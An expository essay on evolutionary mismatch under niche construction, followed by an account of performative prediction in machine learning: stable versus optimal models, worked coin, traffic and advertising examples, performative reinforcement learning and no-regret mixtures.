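Humans change their surroundings more than any other animal, so they are the obvious case for testing whether construction produces mismatch. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued in 1987 that human psychological mechanisms should be adapted to the ancestral conditions in which selection shaped them, "not necessarily to the twentieth-century industrialized world". Evolutionary psychologists point out that our ancestors spent most of the last two million years hunting and gathering in small groups in Africa. They add that psychological mechanisms are unlikely to change quickly because they depend on many genes that evolved to work together.

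Gluckman, Low and Hanson (2020) make a similar argument from medicine in *Anthropocene-related disease* (the Anthropocene is a proposed name for the period in which human activity has had lasting effects on the planet). They argue that beavers and termites build the same thing for many generations and reach an equilibrium with it. But humans keep changing their surroundings, increasingly for comfort, prosperity and stimulation rather than for survival and reproduction. They call humans "niche modifiers" because humans reach no such equilibrium.

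They also argue that people respond to the harm from one invention with another, which may cause harm of its own. Antibiotics were a breakthrough against infection, but careless use in people and routine use in farm animals have helped resistant bacteria spread. Doctors treat one of these, MRSA, with last-resort drugs such as vancomycin, but some strains now resist vancomycin too. Giving up the original invention is seldom acceptable, since hardly anyone would choose to live without antibiotics.

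The evidence is uneven. Antibiotic resistance is well documented, but in that case the bacteria have adapted, and people suffer because their drugs work less well. Gluckman and colleagues also note that non-communicable diseases, such as heart disease and diabetes, cause 63% of deaths worldwide. That share rises when fewer people die young of infections, so by itself it doesn't show that bodies fit modern life badly. Their evidence on digital technology and young people's mental health is largely correlational, so the direction of causation is unclear.

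Laland and Brown reject the view, which they call the "adaptive-lag hypothesis", that modern humans are unusually mismatched to their environment. They accept that every organism lags somewhat because selection takes time, but they argue that niche construction generally improves the match between an animal's behaviour and its environment, and they give three reasons.

### Building to suit oneself

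Animals tend to change their surroundings in ways that benefit them. A squirrel stores acorns, and a wasp cools her nest with drops of water. People have used clothes, fire and shelter to stay within the temperatures their bodies can bear, and Laland and Brown see air conditioning as a continuation of this. Although a city looks very different from the savannah, someone in a heated room may experience much the same temperature as an ancestor did on a mild day. Cups and saucepans also fit human hands, because people stopped making the ones that didn't.

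This argument works well for temperature, because what feels comfortable is usually also safe. It works less well where people's preferences are a poor guide to what is safe. A confectioner also designs for human bodies, by making food taste as good as possible to people who like sugar. If a preference is a heuristic fitted to an earlier environment, changing the current environment to satisfy it can increase mismatch.

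Laland and Brown limit their claim to the short term and to the builder. For example, loggers and timber buyers gain while golden lion tamarins, small monkeys of the Brazilian forest, lose their habitat. They acknowledge that such damage may eventually reduce human fitness too.

### Repairing self-made problems

People can also respond to a problem they have created by changing their surroundings again. When they crowded into towns, they exposed themselves to measles, smallpox, typhoid and other diseases that thrive in dense populations with poor sanitation. Laland and Brown agree that people caused this mismatch themselves. People later built drains and sewage works, purified their water and developed vaccines. Cultural responses like these are usually faster than genetic ones. Some spiders, for example, protect themselves on their webs by making dummy spiders out of silk and the remains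 of prey, but this defence evolved over a long period in which birds ate many spiders.

However, the repair may come late. People lived in crowded towns for thousands of years before they had vaccines or sewage treatment, and a great many died of infections. Laland and Brown acknowledge that finding a solution is not inevitable.

A repair can also create a new mismatch. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* argues that hygiene removed microbes that human immune systems had come to rely on to learn tolerance, leaving people more prone to allergies and autoimmune disease. If so, sanitation did not simply remove a mismatch, though it was still a large gain because the problem it solved was deadly and the one it caused is milder.

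People can also come to depend on repairs. Reading and other close work in childhood brought out short-sightedness in people with certain genes, and glasses corrected it. Laland and Brown note that glasses also weaken selection against those genes, so the genes can become more common. The genes do little harm as long as people have glasses, much as *Buchnera* does well as long as the aphids supply cysteine.

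How much mismatch remains depends on how fast problems arrive, how long repairs take, and how often a repair causes another problem. Suppose a society creates two problems each decade and takes 50 years to solve each. It will have about ten unsolved problems at any time. If half of its repairs create a new problem of the same kind, it will have about 20, and if every repair does, the number will keep growing. Laland and Brown's argument requires repairs to be quick and mostly free of side effects, while Gluckman and colleagues' argument requires problems to arrive faster or repairs to cause more of them. Both papers argue from examples, and neither estimates these quantities.

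### Genetic catch-up

Natural selection may solve a problem that culture doesn't. Human babies can digest lactose, the sugar in milk, but only some adults can. The alleles that let adults digest it are common in populations with a long history of dairy farming. Laland and Brown cite a comparative analysis by Holden and Mace, which found that dairying spread before the alleles did. Dairy farming therefore changed which alleles selection favoured in these populations.

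In their second case, a population of Kwa-speaking farmers in West Africa cleared forest to grow yams. This left more standing water, where mosquitoes bred, and malaria became more common. One copy of the sickle-cell allele gives some protection against malaria, and the allele became more frequent. Other Kwa speakers who farm differently don't show the same increase. The comparison supports farming as the cause, although the groups may differ in other ways.

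The sickle-cell allele helps protect people with one copy against malaria, but people with two copies develop sickle-cell disease. If the allele makes up a tenth of the copies of the gene in a population, and people choose partners without regard to it, about 18% of children will have one copy and 1% will have two. A better response to malaria is possible in principle, but selection can act only on alleles that exist.

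Laland and O'Brien add that populations with traditionally starchy diets have, on average, more copies of the gene for amylase, the enzyme in saliva that breaks down starch. They write that studies of the human genome have found hundreds of genes under recent selection, often in response to changes people made.

Laland and Brown rely on a review by Kingsolver and colleagues for the speed of selection. The review covers 63 studies of 62 species and includes more than 2,500 estimates. The median selection gradient was 0.16, meaning that an individual one standard deviation above the average in a trait has about 16% more reproductive success than the average. Selection of that strength would shift a trait by one standard deviation in about 25 generations, or roughly 500 years for humans. In the standard formula, the change per generation is the gradient multiplied by the trait's heritability,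 the share of its variation due to genes that parents pass on. A shift of one standard deviation in 25 generations is 0.04 standard deviations per generation, so the estimate assumes a heritability of about a quarter. It also assumes that selection acts in the same direction for all 25 generations.

Even at this rate, selection can catch up only with old changes. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* dates agriculture to about 12,000 years ago, industry to 250 years ago and information technology to 50 years ago. At 20 years per generation, people have farmed for 600 generations, which is ample time for selection to act. About 12 generations have passed since industry began, enough for a shift of half a standard deviation. Two or three have passed since the first computers came into wide use, enough for a shift of about a tenth of a standard deviation.

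The examples also involve fairly simple traits, so they can't show how fast psychological mechanisms evolve. Laland and Brown reply that nobody knows the genetic basis of most proposed mechanisms, that there is little evidence that these mechanisms are complex adaptations, and that traits influenced by many genes have evolved quickly in other species. These points weaken the evolutionary psychologists' reason for expecting slow change, but they don't show that human minds have changed.

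Genetic catch-up ends a mismatch that already exists. The lactase alleles spread because, once there was milk to drink, people without them left fewer descendants. Every example of catch-up is therefore also an example of self-made mismatch, which lasted until selection removed it.

### The argument from population growth

Laland and Brown regard human population growth as overwhelming evidence for their view. If most human behaviour were maladaptive, they argue, the population should fall. Instead, it grew rapidly after people adopted farming and, later, modern technology and medicine, which differ most from ancestral conditions. It would be odd if people had begun to thrive as soon as they left the environment they were adapted to.

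Population growth counts against the idea that modern surroundings are, overall, worse for human reproduction. But growth measures births and deaths, so it can't show whether each trait works well. Vaccines and fertilisers can make a population grow even if its members' appetites serve them badly. A disease that kills people at 65, long after most have had their children, hardly affects growth.

Population growth is also the wrong measure because it compares people now with people in the past. People may be doing better than their ancestors but worse than they could, like the mouse that keeps watch where there are no cats. Laland and Brown answer that comparing growth rates also gives information about relative fitness, because farming and medicine have outdone the practices of the Pleistocene, the epoch in which most human evolution took place. The comparison shows that the newer practices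 work better, but not how well people's evolved traits fit those practices.

In 2006 they wrote that no decline in global numbers was expected "for the foreseeable future". The population has kept rising since then, and the UN now puts it at about 8.3 billion, according to *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* (2026), by the German news agency dpa-AFX. But in its 2024 projections, the UN expects the population to peak at 10.29 billion in 2084 and decline before the end of the century. It projects a fertility rate of 2.23 births per woman in 2026.

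The peak may come earlier. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate global fertility in 2026 at no more than 2.19 births per woman, just below the 2.20 they think is needed to keep the population steady. They expect the population to peak at about nine billion around 2056. They acknowledge that the gap is within measurement error. The long downward trend therefore matters more than the exact year in which fertility falls below replacement level.

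The UN's *World Fertility 2024* found that 131 of 237 countries and areas, with about 68% of the world's people, had fertility below 2.1 births per woman, according to Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries having* (2026). China's population fell by 3.4 million in 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand as global population could peak* (2026). Thailand's fertility was 0.87 in 2025. At that rate, 100 women would have about 42 daughters.

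Laland and Brown wrote that the populations of industrial societies were stable, or grew or shrank only slightly, and took this as a sign of mostly adaptive behaviour. Thailand's figure no longer fits that description. By their measure, falling numbers would be evidence of mismatch, and *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* lists very low fertility among the consequences of mismatch. But that inference is as weak as the one from growth. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suggest, in an explanation they call speculative, that modern societies make large families more expensive and childlessness less of a disadvantage. People who respond to these changes may be pursuing their own aims quite well, even though they leave fewer descendants. Whether this counts as mismatch depends on whether we measure success by fitness or by something else, such as health or satisfaction.

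### The exceptions

Laland and Brown concede that some mismatch remains. Their main example is the taste for salt, fat and sugar, which makes many people ill now that farming and industry supply all three in abundance. They also mention destructive drug use, and explain that harmful habits can spread through a culture because it takes effort for each person to check whether what others do is worth copying.

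They suggest that diet pills, genetic engineering or natural selection may eventually deal with the excess of food. Gluckman and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the drugs, surgery and apps tried against obesity had been largely ineffective. Both papers predate the wide use of semaglutide and similar drugs for weight loss, so neither has evidence on whether a repair of this kind is now under way.

Laland and Brown describe these cases as exceptions and suspect that humans lag less than other primates do, but they offer no measurements for this comparison. By following their tastes for salt, fat and sugar, people changed how much of each was available, and this caused the mismatch that now makes those tastes misleading. The same pattern may be common elsewhere.

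### A simulated population that builds

Simulations can isolate the effects of niche construction. In *Dynamics of niche construction in adaptable populations evolving in diverse environments*, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) let niche construction evolve together with two ways of adapting, plasticity and evolvability. Plasticity is an individual's ability to cope with varied conditions during its life, and evolvability in their model is the mutation rate.

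Their world is a row of up to 100 niches. The state of niche *n* is a single number,

eₙ = 0.6 + 0.01*n* + bₙ,

where bₙ is the change that agents have made. Niches with higher states hold more agents. In each generation, bₙ falls to half its previous value, and the agents that reproduce in the niche then add to it or subtract from it. If they add 0.1 per generation in total, bₙ approaches 0.2, which is as big as the natural difference between niches 20 places apart. Once they leave, it halves every generation. This is ecological inheritance that wears off.

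Each agent has four genes, which set its preferred state, its plasticity, its mutation rate and how much it builds. A more plastic agent tolerates a wider range of states but does less well in its preferred one. The researchers ran the model with two kinds of selection. Under global selection, agents compete across the whole world on their average fitness in the niches where they can survive. Under local selection, they compete separately within each niche, so an agent that can live in several niches has more chances to reproduce.

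With global selection and only one niche, the population died out in all ten runs. The agents had pushed the niche's state up in half of the runs and down in the other half. Their niche construction changed conditions faster than they could adapt, even with high plasticity and mutation rates. The population died out in four of ten runs with 20 niches, three with 50, and two with 100. Ten runs are too few to show whether survival differs between 20 and 100 niches, but the population clearly survived more often with many niches than with one. With many niches, agents could leave a niche they had altered, and the alteration faded while they were away.

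In worlds of 100 niches, building also led to greater plasticity under global selection and much higher mutation rates under local selection. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier think high plasticity would have been a drawback under local selection, because agents able to live in many niches would also build in many niches and make all of them less predictable. Agents that kept to fewer niches built in a more coordinated way. The amount of building varied about a hundred times less within a niche than under global selection, and the niches became more different from one another.

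Under global selection, nine of ten runs with 100 niches produced what the researchers call an arms race. The agents gathered in a few neighbouring niches, and by chance their combined building pushed the state of those niches slightly up or down. Selection then favoured agents that preferred the new state. These agents could also live in the next niche, where they built in the same direction, and the population kept moving this way until it reached the end of the row. Populations that couldn't build stayed near the middle. In another run, the agents made their niches uninhabitable, moved next door, and came back once the damage had faded. After many repeats, they died out when their building turned positive, because their mutation rate had become too low to adapt.

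Only the agents change the simulated world, so every shift in it is self-induced. The simulation shows that adaptation can fail to keep pace with a population's own effects on its environment. But it is not a fair test of Laland and Brown's first reason, because an agent's genes fix how much it builds regardless of the state of its niche. It therefore can't counteract a change as it happens, as termites do. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier suggest adding building that responds to conditions, which might well make extinction less common.

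### What the sceptics dispute

Many evolutionary biologists accept the examples of niche construction but doubt that explaining them requires a new theory. In *The Niche Construction Perspective* (2014), Laland defended niche construction theory, while Scott-Phillips and three other co-authors criticised it. All five agreed that organisms change their environments, that biologists had studied this long before the theory had a name, and that standard evolutionary theory can deal with it.

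The sceptics define evolution as change in gene frequencies. They recognise four processes that produce it: natural selection, mutation, migration and genetic drift, which is random change from one generation to the next. Niche construction can cause selection, but so can a change in the climate, and they don't call the climate an evolutionary process. In their view, dairy farming changed people's diet, and natural selection then favoured the lactase alleles in the ordinary way. Laland thinks this leaves out too much, because the farming was not a chance event and it biased selection in one direction for generations. He thinks anything that systematically biases selection should count as an evolutionary process.

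Researchers also disagree about whether niche construction systematically fits environments to organisms, which bears directly on mismatch. The sceptics see no reason to expect this. Parasites competing inside a host, for example, may use up its resources so fast that they kill it sooner. The sceptics also object that niche construction includes every effect an organism has on the world, down to the warm air around its body, and they know of nothing that would sort the helpful effects from the harmful ones. Laland answers that organisms that altered their surroundings at random could not stay alive, and that selection or learning would remove building habits that were harmful on average. He accepts that effects that help now may do harm after accumulating for generations.

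Laland's argument is convincing for structures such as nests and mounds, which natural selection has shaped because they benefit the builder. It is weaker for by-products such as waste, whose harm may come late or fall on others. Both sides think data could in principle show how often construction improves fit, though they disagree about how easy this would be. Until someone collects those data, Laland and Brown's claim that construction generally improves fit rests on the examples they chose.

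Their other two reasons don't depend on whether niche construction is an evolutionary process or only a cause of one. Sewers reduce typhoid either way, and the spread of the sickle-cell allele is natural selection by anyone's definition. The dispute also has no bearing on the mismatches, such as the harm a taste for sugar may do to people who live among cheap sweets.

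## Performative prediction: models that change the data they are judged on

A bank that expects a loan applicant to default may charge them a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. The paper describes mathematically what happens when developers keep retraining a model on data that the model has influenced. Its definitions let us calculate mismatch, which biologists writing about niche construction have mostly debated using examples.

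Economists had discussed the problem much earlier. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that the tools of economics and statistics could not forecast the economy, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true. Suppose a forecast of a candidate's vote share affects how people vote. If the forecast is 0%, the result can't be lower, and if it is 100%, the result can't be higher. So if the result changes without jumps as the forecast changes, the two must be equal for at least one forecast.

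### The distribution map

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. The loss ℓ(*z*; θ) measures how badly that model does on a case *z*. A model's performative risk, PR(θ), is its average loss on the data its deployment produces.

Developers who retrain a model compare candidates on data that the current model helped to produce. Perdomo and colleagues therefore also define the decoupled performative risk,

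DPR(θ, θ′) = the average of ℓ(*z*; θ′) when *z* comes from D(θ).

Here θ is the model in use, which shapes the data, and θ′ is the model we judge on those data. Performative risk is the case where the two are the same, so PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ).

A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the first model produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A model's performative risk is its loss on the data that it would itself produce, and a performatively optimal model is one with the lowest performative risk.

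We can now write mismatch as a formula:

mismatch(θ) = DPR(θ, θ) − min over θ′ of DPR(θ, θ′).

This difference can't be negative, because θ is itself one of the candidates in the minimum. It is zero exactly when θ attains the minimum, which is the definition of a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues don't call this difference mismatch, so the name is an interpretation. But the difference fits the earlier definition, because it compares the rule in use with the best-fitted one while holding the environment fixed. Farina and Perdomo (2026) use the same difference in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* to measure how far a model is from stable.

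The minimum covers only the kind of model the developers are willing to use, so a straight-line model can have no mismatch in this sense even if a curve would fit the data much better.

Developers can measure mismatch after deployment by collecting new data, fitting a second model to them and comparing the two. Checking whether a model is optimal is harder because, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, data from one deployment generally don't show how well any other model would do once people had responded to it.

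### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate these definitions with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Before each flip, the forecaster sees a feature X, which is either 1 or −1. A model with parameter θ gives heads a probability of 0.5 + θX. The real probability is 0.5 + μX + εθX, where μ is the bias the coin would have without the forecast's effect and ε is the strength of that effect. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, with heads as 1 and tails as 0.

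In an example where μ and ε are both 0.2, the first model has θ = 0 and always predicts 50%. When X is 1, the coin lands heads 70% of the time, so retraining gives θ = 0.2. Deploying that model raises the probability of heads to 74%, so the next retraining gives 0.24, and the one after that gives 0.248. The values converge to μ/(1 − ε), which is 0.25.

| θ | Predicted chance of heads when X = 1 | Real chance | Performative risk | Mismatch |
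|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.2500 | 0.0400 |
| 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 | 0.0016 |
| 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% | 0.1886 | 0.0001 |
| 0.25 (stable) | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 | 0 |
| 0.333 (optimal) | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 | 0.0044 |

The performative optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.333. This model exaggerates how lopsided the coin is, but it has the lowest loss because the exaggeration makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. A developer who noticed the mismatch and retrained would get θ = 0.267, and the loss on the existing data would fall from 0.1833 to 0.1789. Once the new model was in use, the coin would become less lopsided and the loss would rise to 0.1860.

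Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of lowering performative risk. Learning means fitting the current data better, and steering means moving the data to where prediction is easier. Replacing the stable model of the coin with the optimal one raises the loss on the old data by 0.0069, but the resulting change in the data lowers the loss by 0.0111.

Steering a coin to make it more predictable is harmless, but a bank could also reduce its prediction errors by charging some borrowers so much that they would almost certainly default. "Optimal" here means only that the chosen loss is as low as possible. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term "performative power" for a separate matter, how far a firm can steer people in this way.

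### When retraining settles down

Retraining the coin's model converges because the coin responds weakly to the forecast. Perdomo and colleagues call a distribution map ε-sensitive if, for any two models,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

The right-hand side contains the ordinary distance between the two sets of parameters. W₁ is the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a heap of earth, W₁ is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels. For the coin, raising θ by 0.1 changes the outcome of 2% of flips, each by a distance of 1, so the data move by 0.02 and the sensitivity is 0.02/0.1 = 0.2.

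Their main theorem also uses two properties of the loss. The loss is γ-strongly convex if, as a function of the parameters, it curves upwards at least as sharply as the parabola (γ/2)θ², which gives it a single minimum. It is β-smooth if its slope with respect to the parameters changes by at most β for each unit of change in the data or in the parameters. If the loss has both properties and ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from that model by at most εβ/γ.

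The proof bounds how much one change in the model affects the next retraining. Changing the parameters by a distance *d* moves the data by at most ε*d*, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most βε*d*. Because the loss has curvature γ, this moves the parameters that minimize it by at most βε*d*/γ. If ε is below the threshold, that distance is less than *d*, so each retraining changes the model less than the one before.

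For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so the threshold is 1. The distance from the stable model should therefore shrink to a fifth of its previous value each round, and it does, from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002.

Perdomo and colleagues also ran simulations using data on 18,357 people, with ten facts about each person and a record of whether they defaulted. They assumed that applicants would adjust three of these facts, such as their number of open credit lines, to look more creditworthy. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly. When the researchers took one small step towards a better model in each round, instead of retraining fully, the model converged even for some responses too strong for their theorem to guarantee convergence. The simulations can't show how real borrowers behave, because the researchers chose how applicants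 would respond.

### When it doesn't

Every condition in the theorem matters. In one counterexample by Perdomo and colleagues, the loss is squared error, the model is a single number θ, and the outcome is 1 + εθ. For this loss β equals γ, so the threshold is again 1. With ε above 1, the forecasts grow without bound because each higher forecast produces an even higher outcome.

A negative ε makes retraining fail in another way. Suppose θ forecasts how far traffic on a road will exceed its usual level, in hundreds of cars an hour. Drivers overreact by avoiding the road, so the average outcome is 1 − 1.2θ. The sensitivity is 1.2, because only the size of the effect counts. Starting from a forecast of 0, retraining gives forecasts of 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.488 and 1.586. The forecast of 100 extra cars keeps 120 away, so traffic is 20 cars below its usual level. The next forecast is therefore −0.2,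 which draws drivers back and raises traffic to 124 cars above its usual level.

A forecast of about 45 extra cars would come true, as Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon would expect. Retraining reaches this forecast only if it starts with it, because each new forecast is 1.2 times as far from it as the previous one. The mismatch, the squared gap between the forecast and the average outcome, grows by 44% each round.

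If a small change in the forecast can make outcomes jump, there may be no stable model. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least 0.5 and 1 if it is lower, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Such jumps are common wherever people act on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo cite evidence from public schools in Wisconsin, where students with predicted scores below a cutoff are flagged for extra help, and the chances of graduating jump at that cutoff.

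Retraining can also fail when the loss has no curvature, even if the data respond only weakly to the model. If the loss is linear in θ, the best model is always at one end of the permitted range, and even a tiny slope determines which end. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, retraining moves θ back and forth between −1 and 1 for any ε above zero.

### Stable and bad

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the worst possible model. The data are a single value, *z* = εθ, and the loss is −βθ*z* + (γ/2)θ². Let β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.8. We can think of θ as how much a shop advertises a product, on a scale from 0 to 1. The public's interest depends on the advertising and equals 0.8θ. Advertising costs θ²/2 and brings in θ times that interest.

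At full effort the shop makes a profit of 0.3. Given the existing interest of 0.8, an effort of 0.8 would earn slightly more, so the shop cuts back. Interest then falls to 0.64 and profit to 0.192. The shop adjusts again, and its profit drops to 0.123. It ends up with no advertising, no interest and no profit, which is the worst result on the scale. Each cut was the best response to the interest at the time, and the mismatch fell steadily from 0.02 to zero.

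This happens whenever ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, here between 0.5 and 1. Retraining converges throughout that range, so convergence is no sign that a model is good. Mismatch and performance can also fall together, which is easy to miss if one thinks of mismatch as the harm caused by a changed environment.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are at most 2*L*ε/γ apart, where *L* is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data. A stable model is therefore close to optimal if the data hardly respond to it. For the shop, however, the bound is 1.6, which rules nothing out because no two levels of effort are more than 1 apart.

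To find an optimal model, developers have to anticipate how deploying it will change the data. Miller and colleagues suggest first estimating the distribution map and then choosing the model that does best under that estimate. In the coin example, a forecaster who deployed θ = 0 and θ = 0.2 would see heads 70% and 74% of the time when X was 1. If the forecaster assumed the effect was linear, they could calculate that ε is 0.2 and go directly to the optimum, θ = 0.333. Estimating the four-point difference with a standard error of one point would take about 4,000 flips with X = 1 for each model, and with many parameters the forecaster would have to try many more models.

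### Policies that change how the world responds

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states are the same for every policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) lets both depend on the policy. One of its examples is a self-driving car that changes how pedestrians and other drivers behave, so its designers' understanding of the streets becomes outdated.

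Let V(π, π′) be the total reward that policy π′ would earn in the environment that results from deploying π, with later rewards counting for less. A policy π is stable if no π′ makes V(π, π′) higher than V(π, π), and optimal if it maximizes V(π, π). The corresponding mismatch is the highest value of V(π, π′) over all π′, minus V(π, π).

In the simplest case that Mandal and colleagues discuss, an agent has two actions and takes action *a* with probability θ. Action *a* earns 0.5 − εθ and action *b* earns 0.5 + εθ. Always taking *b* is stable and earns 0.5 per step. If ε is 0.2, the agent earns the most, 0.525 per step on average, by taking *a* 25% of the time, because occasionally using *a* makes *b* more rewarding. But *b* then earns 0.55 each time it is used, so retraining makes the agent switch to *b* entirely, and the reward falls back to 0.5.

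Retraining a policy has the same weakness as retraining with a linear loss: total reward has no curvature, so a tiny change in the rewards can make the best policy jump from one action to another. Mandal and colleagues therefore regularise the objective by subtracting a penalty, (λ/2)‖*d*‖², where *d* lists how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The penalty is smallest when the agent spreads its choices evenly, and a larger λ makes the policy change more gradually.

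If we add this penalty to the two-action example with ε = 0.2 and count only the next reward, retraining changes θ to 0.5 − 0.2θ/λ, or to 0 if that is negative. Starting from θ = 0, the agent alternates between 0.5 and 0 forever if λ is 0.1. If λ is 0.4, θ goes through 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.3125 and approaches a third, where the agent earns 0.522. The penalty with λ = 0.4 stops the swings and brings the agent close to the optimum, but a very large λ would make it choose *a* half the time and earn only 0.5.

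Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges if

λ > 12S^(3/2)(2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴.

S is the number of states, ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of the rewards and of the transitions between states, and γ is now the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. This condition is very demanding. For ten states, a discount factor of 0.9, a reward sensitivity of 0.01 and a transition sensitivity of zero, λ would have to exceed about 76,000, and the agent would practically ignore its rewards. Some of the researchers' simulations converged with λ = 1, so the condition is probably much stricter than necessary. The researchers also prove that the resulting policy is close to optimal for the original rewards when both sensitivities are small enough.

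In the simulations, an agent guides a figure across a grid to a goal. Entering most cells carries a penalty of 0.01, and entering a dangerous one carries a penalty of 0.5. Other agents, each with a slightly different map, can overrule a move by majority vote. They adapt to the first agent's policy and are part of its environment. When they reacted very sharply to small differences in value, retraining with λ = 1 never converged. When they reacted more mildly, retraining converged only if λ was large enough, and it converged sooner as λ increased.

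Mandal and colleagues also had the agent improve its policy in small steps instead of retraining fully. In these runs they measured the agent's mismatch, the gap between its score and the best possible score in the current environment, as a share of that best score. Both the policy and the mismatch settled when the steps were small and diverged when they were large. In further runs, where the agent had to learn about the changed environment from sample journeys, it only got near the stable policy, though more journeys brought it closer. The experiments tested whether policies settle, so they don't show how much less reward a settled policy earns than the optimal one.

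### Slow responses and outside changes

In the models so far, the environment responds fully before the next retraining. Pedestrians probably need months to get used to self-driving cars. Farina and Perdomo describe a rule for such cases, which Brown, Hod and Kalemaj introduced:

Dₜ = (1 − α)Dₜ₋₁ + αD(θₜ).

Here α is the share of the response that happens in each round. If α is 0.5 in the traffic example, half of the data in each round reflect the newest forecast and half reflect the previous conditions. This stops the swings. When drivers respond immediately, developers can get a similar effect by retraining on all the data so far, not only the latest round. The table gives the forecasts in cars above the usual level.

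| Round | Immediate response, latest data | Half the response each round, latest data | Immediate response, all data so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | −20 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 124 | 46 | 44 |
| 5 | −49 | 45 | 45 |
| 6 | 159 | 45 | 45 |

A slow response helps here because drivers overreact, and the delay reduces each overreaction. If forecasts of heavy traffic attracted cars instead, with ε = +1.2, the forecasts would still diverge, only more slowly.

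Real environments also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Farina and Perdomo discuss a framework from 2026, partially performative prediction, in which

Dₜ = (1 − αₜ)D(θₜ) + αₜPₜ.

Pₜ is an outside distribution that the model doesn't affect, and αₜ is now its share of the data. The formula combines self-induced and exogenous shift. If Pₜ keeps changing, the stable model changes too, and the model has to be retrained to keep up.

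A self-induced effect can reduce or increase adaptive lag, the error that arises because a model is always one retraining out of date. Suppose a new housing estate adds 16 cars to a road between each retraining and the next. If drivers ignore the forecast, it will always be 16 cars too low. If every extra car in the forecast keeps 0.6 cars away, the same estate raises traffic by only 10 cars per round, and the forecast is 10 too low. If every extra car in the forecast attracts 0.6 cars, traffic rises by 40 per round, and the forecast is 40 too low.

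### Choosing among models at random

Retraining on all past data is a no-regret algorithm. Regret is the total loss of a sequence of models minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best on the same data. An algorithm has no regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero whatever data arrive.

Farina and Perdomo prove that any such algorithm leads to a form of stability. Suppose developers keep the models from all T rounds and pick one at random for each case. On the data this mixture produces, no single model would do better on average than the mixture by more than the regret divided by T. The proof requires the loss to be bounded but assumes nothing about how people respond, so the result holds even when their responses are abrupt or strong.

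In the example where the outcome flips at 0.5, no single model is stable. But starting from θ = 1, retraining on all the data so far gives 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching 1/2. By Farina and Perdomo's formula, the mismatch of the mixture after 1,000 rounds is at most about 0.008. The mixture also approaches the performative optimum in this example, though it doesn't always do so in general.

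The result matters because a single stable model can be very hard to find even where one exists. Farina and Perdomo report a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding one is PPAD-hard above the threshold γ/β. Nobody knows an efficient method for PPAD-hard problems, which include finding a Nash equilibrium in a game.

But stability is a weaker property for a mixture than for a single model. In the flipping example, when the forecast is exactly 1/2, the outcome is always 0, so a forecast of 0 would be perfect for the data at that moment. The individual models' mismatch stays at about 0.25, while the mixture's mismatch goes to zero. This happens only because the mixture is compared with one fixed model across all rounds. A forecaster who could adapt to whichever model was in use would easily do better.

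Farina and Perdomo extend the proof to environments that depend on every earlier model, including partially performative ones. They also extend it to several learners who shape the same data, whose retraining can otherwise become chaotic. The guarantee again compares a sequence of models with one fixed model, so it is weak when every fixed model predicts badly. On the road where traffic rises by 16 cars per round, for example, any fixed forecast soon becomes useless.

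### What the theory leaves out

The most important simplification Perdomo and colleagues make is a fixed distribution map, which means that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. In biologists' models of niche construction, by contrast, the effect of building depends on what earlier generations built. People's responses also depend on the past. Loan applicants who have learned how to satisfy one credit model, for example, will respond differently when the bank brings it back.

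One can treat the history as part of the environment's state, as in the rule for slow responses. But most convergence proofs then require each model's effect to be smooth and weak. Farina and Perdomo avoid this requirement only by settling for the comparison with a fixed model.

Perdomo and colleagues also measure the size of a change to a model by the distance between its old and new parameters, which suits simple models. But two large neural networks can have very different parameters and make nearly the same predictions, or have similar parameters and make quite different predictions. For such networks, a single ε may be of little use in predicting how people will respond.

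The basic theorem also assumes that developers see the whole distribution. When they have only samples, Perdomo and colleagues' proof requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten features and an outcome, that number could easily be in the hundreds of billions. Farina and Perdomo need far fewer samples, but their guarantee is for the mixture.

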